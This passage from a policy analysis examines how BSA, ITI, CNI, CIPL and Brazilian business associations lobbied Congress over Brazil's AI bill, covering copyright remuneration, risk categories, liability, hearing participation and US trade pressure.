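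The creators' side points to licensing deals as proof that companies can pay. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI and then settled, while *O Estado de S. Paulo* has licensed its content to the company. Souza called the *Folha* settlement a kind of confession, which goes too far because companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The deals show that a leading AI company will pay some large newspapers, but not that a start-up could pay or that small newspapers would get an offer. Their terms are usually confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the price was fair.

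### Proposals in the Chamber

Souza told the August hearing that the government wants payment to be due whenever a system is on the Brazilian market, even if it was trained abroad. The São Paulo company would then save nothing on copyright by moving its computers to Texas. Branco warned that applying Brazilian law in this way might conflict with international law. The rule could also be hard to enforce, since a newspaper would need to know what a foreign company had copied.

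The government also wants to give individual creators a right to payment that they cannot sign away, and to require them and small businesses to collect payment through associations. Platforms would have to provide a working way to opt out and could not punish publishers for using it, for example by removing them from search results.

Schirru proposed a levy on large generative AI companies to fund public AI infrastructure, culture and a basic income for creative workers. The money would reach people whom licensing deals don't cover. Pita objected that copyright is a private right, so creators could still sue companies that had paid the levy.

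Other proposals would weaken the chapter. The Brazilian software association ABES and agribusiness groups want Congress to adopt the EU's opt-out model or remove the copyright provisions, according to The Rio Times. In July 2026 Gandelman warned IAB that the Chamber was discussing removing all or part of the chapter. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not presented his report by the August hearing, so his position on these changes is not known.

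Removing the chapter would free BSA's members from the remuneration clause but would not give them the exception BSA requested in 2022. They would be left with the 1998 law. BSA considered that law uncertain, and Souza believes the members are already infringing copyright under it. The EU's opt-out model would suit them better than the 1998 law.

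## How did BSA's lobbying compare with that of other industry groups?

BSA filed alone, while most other business groups active on the bill wrote joint letters or spoke at hearings. These groups largely agreed with BSA that Brazil should rely on existing law and regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. BSA used its 2022 paper to suggest what a new law should contain, whereas the Brazilian groups spent much of their effort asking Congress to slow down.

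### The joint letters

Business groups sent Congress at least four joint letters about AI regulation, and BSA signed none of them. It may have preferred to keep its own wording, or its members may have relied on other associations to sign for them.

On 7 November 2023 the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, which included the software association ABES, the AI association ABRIA and the internet association ALAI, published an open letter, *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The coalition asked the Senate to extend the term of its AI committee, the CTIA, and to wait for the G7 countries to finish their own work on AI governance. It argued that the jurists' report was already out of date because generative AI had reached the Brazilian public only a month before the jurists delivered it.

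The coalition also opposed the bill's fixed risk categories and wanted each sector's regulator to write its own rules. It cited the civil aviation agency, which had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006 and surely knows more about aircraft than a central AI authority would. The example applies less well to software that sorts job applications, since no agency supervises recruitment as closely as aviation. BSA was closer to the jurists on risk categories, because it accepted a high-risk category as long as it was narrow.

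ABES and 35 other bodies, including hospitals, drug companies and credit bureaus, went further in an undated letter, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*. They wanted Congress to study the impact of any general AI law before voting on it. They also opposed a central regulator with the power to make rules and impose penalties. They attached a list of rules that already apply to AI, such as the central bank's requirements for credit models.

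Another joint letter is dated 3 May 2024, nine days after Gomes published his April text. Twenty-four associations from more than ten sectors signed Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). They complained that the bill had grown from about 40 articles to 70 and that the committee planned to vote that same month. They welcomed some of the additions, including supervised test environments and a larger role for sector regulators, but had five objections:

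- A dominant central authority would come into conflict with existing agencies.
- The civil and consumer codes already provide for strict liability, so a new regime would discourage investment.
- New individual rights could lead to mass lawsuits.
- New penalties would punish companies twice for the same conduct.
- Assessments and other governance duties would cost too much.

The associations' second objection differed from BSA's position. BSA had asked the jurists to endorse fault-based liability, while the associations preferred to leave the existing codes unchanged, even though these sometimes make companies pay without proof of fault.

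The fourth letter was about copyright. According to ABES, 13 associations asked senators to remove the copyright rules from the bill and discuss them separately, or else to recognise AI training as legal while letting copyright holders opt out. Four of the 13 represent agriculture, and another is the American Chamber of Commerce for Brazil. The second option offered copyright holders more than BSA's 2022 request, which did not mention an opt-out.

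ABES signed both this letter, in which 13 associations asked senators to change copyright law in developers' favour, and the one with 36 signatories. The second letter's annex states that AI training must follow copyright law and that the parties can agree on payment by contract. Describing the present law is compatible with asking for a new one, but the annex also presents existing copyright law as an adequate answer to worries about AI.

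### ITI's requests

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another Washington trade association, is the group most like BSA. It had 80 members in 2022, including internet companies and makers of computers and network equipment, so it represented a wider part of the industry.

ITI (2022) sent its comments to the Jurists' Committee on 10 June, eleven days after BSA (2022) emailed its own. Both associations advised the jurists to regulate uses of AI and to add rules only where existing law had gaps. ITI gave more attention to the definition of AI. It wanted to limit the definition to systems that learn, to keep the law from covering nearly all modern software. It also wanted lighter treatment for systems that do not deal with people, such as those that analyse weather-sensor data.

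ITI returned on 4 September 2024, when its vice-president Courtney Lang testified to the CTIA by video. The transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) is based on simultaneous interpretation and unclear in places, but her three main requests are easy to follow.

Lang wanted the committee to delete articles 5 and 6, which gave rights to individuals, and to rely on companies' duties in article 18 for high-risk systems. She argued that the articles treated AI as a danger to human rights throughout its development, although the risk usually arises when somebody uses it. Companies might also have to collect more personal data to honour the rights. But without those rights to invoke, affected people may depend on a regulator to enforce the companies' duties. Someone refused a loan, for example, would be in a weaker position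 if the regulator had other priorities.

She also asked for a narrower high-risk category. The draft already excluded tools that did not determine the outcome of a decision, and she suggested adding the EU AI Act's exception for narrow procedural tasks. These exceptions would cover a program that only sorts forms. They are harder to apply when software recommends a decision and a busy employee nearly always accepts it, because the company can say the employee decided.

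Her last request was to apply the duties for general-purpose AI only to the most advanced models, since many general-purpose systems have low-risk uses. She added that the duties should cover only what a provider can reasonably deal with during design and development. Gomes's November redraft moved in this direction by linking the duties to systemic risk. BSA took a similar view of frontier models in its July 2026 letter on American law.

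### The industrial confederation and CIPL

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) spoke at the same hearing. Its lawyer, Christina Aires, described factories full of AI systems in which machines communicate only with other machines and no personal data is involved. CNI feared that such systems would acquire new paperwork without making anyone safer. She asked the senators to:

- apply the rules only once a product reaches the market
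- make the lists of risky uses exhaustive
- require preliminary assessments only where a system's risk is in doubt.

Aires, speaking for CNI, said she agreed with everything the earlier speakers had said, including Lang, who had placed most of the risk at the point of use. CNI had reason to object, because manufacturers that buy AI software are deployers, and BSA wanted deployers to carry many of the duties. But the hearing was about self-regulation, so the speakers had little reason to argue over how to divide those duties between suppliers and customers, and could more easily agree that the law should demand less.

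The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, was friendlier to the bill. The firm and more than 85 companies fund CIPL, though it says it does not speak for any of them. In its comments on the original bill, CIPL praised the risk-based approach and supported transparency, explanations and ways for people to seek redress.

CIPL mainly asked for a system's risk level to be a rebuttable presumption, so that a company could show that its own use of a listed system was not dangerous. CIPL wanted this to apply to banned uses as well as high-risk ones, which would make the bans much weaker. It wanted each party's liability to depend on its share in causing the harm and its ability to reduce it, which is close to BSA's principle. It also wanted to protect confidential information in the public database of high-risk AI.

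The industry did not agree on everything. CIPL supported explanations for individuals, while Luis Fernando Prado, who also spoke in September, wanted to drop the bill's explainability requirement because he considered it too vague. The Senate introduced him as a lawyer and lecturer. Nine months later he spoke in the Chamber of Deputies for ABRIA, the AI association. He may not have represented ABRIA in 2024, but his case shows how hard it can be to tell independent experts from lobbyists.

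### Speakers in the Chamber

BSA was also absent when the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies. Capital Digital (2025) listed 29 requests that deputies had filed by 28 May 2025, nearly all naming guests for hearings. CNI appears in four and ABES in three, but BSA appears in none. One deputy who wanted to hear the private sector's view asked for CNI, the technology association Brasscom and several others, and for someone from Microsoft, Google or IBM.

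The Special Committee held eleven hearings with outside speakers between June and September. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, a study for Data Privacy Brasil, calculated each sector's share of the speakers:

| Sector | Share |
|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% |
| Government | 27.7% |
| Civil society | 21.6% |
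| Technical and scientific community | 15% |

These figures add up to 97.4%. The first three are averages of the percentages for the individual hearings. The same method gives 17.6% for the technical and scientific community, which brings the total to 100%. The published 15% is therefore probably a mistake.

Rodrigues and colleagues classified speakers by the affiliation on the official list. They counted non-profit associations as private if all their members came from industry, but put the record companies' group Pro-Música Brasil and the publishers' association SNEL under civil society. They also put the Instituto Millenium, which belonged to the coalition behind the November 2023 letter, under civil society. The researchers acknowledge that this boundary can be disputed. Moving these three speakers to the private sector would raise its share to about 39% and cut civil society's to 16%.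 Record companies and AI developers want opposite things on copyright, so even this larger private sector would not be a single lobby.

The list of speakers includes Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon Web Services and IBM, all BSA members in 2022, but not BSA itself. The four spoke as companies, so their statements are not evidence of BSA's position. Their presence may have given BSA less reason to ask to speak.

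### Pressure through US trade policy

American companies can also ask their own government to put pressure on Brazil. Section 301 of the US Trade Act lets the US Trade Representative investigate another country's practices and respond with measures such as tariffs. The Trade Representative opened a case on Brazil in 2025, covering digital trade and other subjects.

The National Foreign Trade Council, a US business group, used the case to attack the AI bill. NFTC (2025) listed the bill among several "harmful digital policy measures" that it claimed would prevent fair competition between American and Chinese companies in Brazil. This argument is weak for the AI bill, which would apply to Chinese developers too. Public Citizen and Data Privacy Brasil Research were more sceptical of the case, and their *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR-2025-0043* (2025) referred to Brazil's "supposedly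 illegal and unfair trade practices".

In 2026 the US Trade Representative found against Brazil and proposed a response. Its findings include complaints about ethanol tariffs and illegal deforestation (USTR, 2026). No evidence found so far shows that the AI bill influenced the decision.

No BSA comment to the Trade Representative on the bill has turned up either. However, on 30 January 2026 BSA (2026) made a submission to the Trade Representative's Special 301 review, a separate annual examination of how other countries protect intellectual property. BSA urged the US government to promote American copyright flexibilities for AI, including fair use, among trading partners. BSA's summary of the submission does not name Brazil, but Brazil would have to rewrite much of the Senate's copyright chapter to adopt those flexibilities. In April 2026 BSA (2026) also published a trade agenda, in which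 it called on governments to modernise digital trade rules and reduce fragmentation.

### Complaints about business influence

Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, researchers and members of the communication rights group Diracom, blamed the committee's failure to vote on the bill earlier in 2024 on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, along with resistance from the political right. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, they described negotiations in which senators and ministries added exceptions to the text. They also thought the federal government had begun to support a weaker bill after its economic ministries joined the talks, "possibly" under the influence of business, but they offered no direct evidence of that influence.

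Part of the complaint is about secrecy. Ronaldo Lemos, a director of the research institute ITS Rio, told the September 2024 hearing that the Senate published the responses to its public consultation only after someone filed a freedom of information request. Lemos criticised the bill for copying Europe and neglecting competitiveness, so he is not an opponent of business on this issue.

On 10 December 2025, 49 organisations wrote to Chamber deputies because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had still not released his text. Transparência Brasil, one of the signatories, published the letter. The signatories wanted equal or at least balanced numbers of speakers from each sector, and complained that the first hearing with guests had included only one person from a civil society organisation. Rodrigues and colleagues counted two, because they also counted the Brazilian Computer Society. They also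 praised the Chamber for publishing recordings and transcripts, which let outsiders check what each speaker had asked for.

Business groups say their requests serve the public interest. Aires argued that factories could become uncompetitive without AI, and that the state needs taxes from a growing economy to pay for social rights. The 24 associations also called for a longer consultation that included civil society and academics. Both sides complained about the process, but delay was more useful to the associations because it postponed duties they opposed.

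### Why credit is hard to assign

Aires told the senators that she could no longer remember who had made one of the suggestions, because she had been agreeing with everyone. It is similarly hard to tell whose suggestions led to particular changes in the bill.

The larger role for sector regulators in the November 2024 text is hard to attribute to any one group. BSA had asked for something similar in 2022, and the 2023 coalition, the 24 associations and CNI had made similar requests. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, also argued for sector rules when he opened the September hearing, and he may have reached this view independently of these groups. Because a company can belong to several associations and also lobby under its own name, the number of requests may overstate the number of independent groups behind them.

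The preliminary assessment is a similar case. Prado complained that the text under discussion in September required every developer and deployer to assess every system and keep the records for five years. CNI and the 24 associations also objected to the assessments. The digital rights coalition asked for a mandatory assessment in 2025, which suggests that the Senate had since made the requirement less strict. If it did, any of these objections could have been the reason.

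Influence is easier to infer when a distinctive request is followed by a closely matching change. Data Privacy Brasil linked the removal of worker protections to CNI, which had an unusually direct interest in the subject. CNI had also asked for provisions from Brazil's Innovation Law and for lighter rules for innovation that solves Brazilian problems. The November text then simplified the duties for such projects, in wording close to the first article of that law. CNI is therefore a likely source, although a ministry could have suggested the same wording.

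CNI did not get everything it wanted. It had asked for exhaustive lists of risky uses, and Valente and Martins feared that the negotiators would agree, but the November text still allowed regulators to add new high-risk systems.
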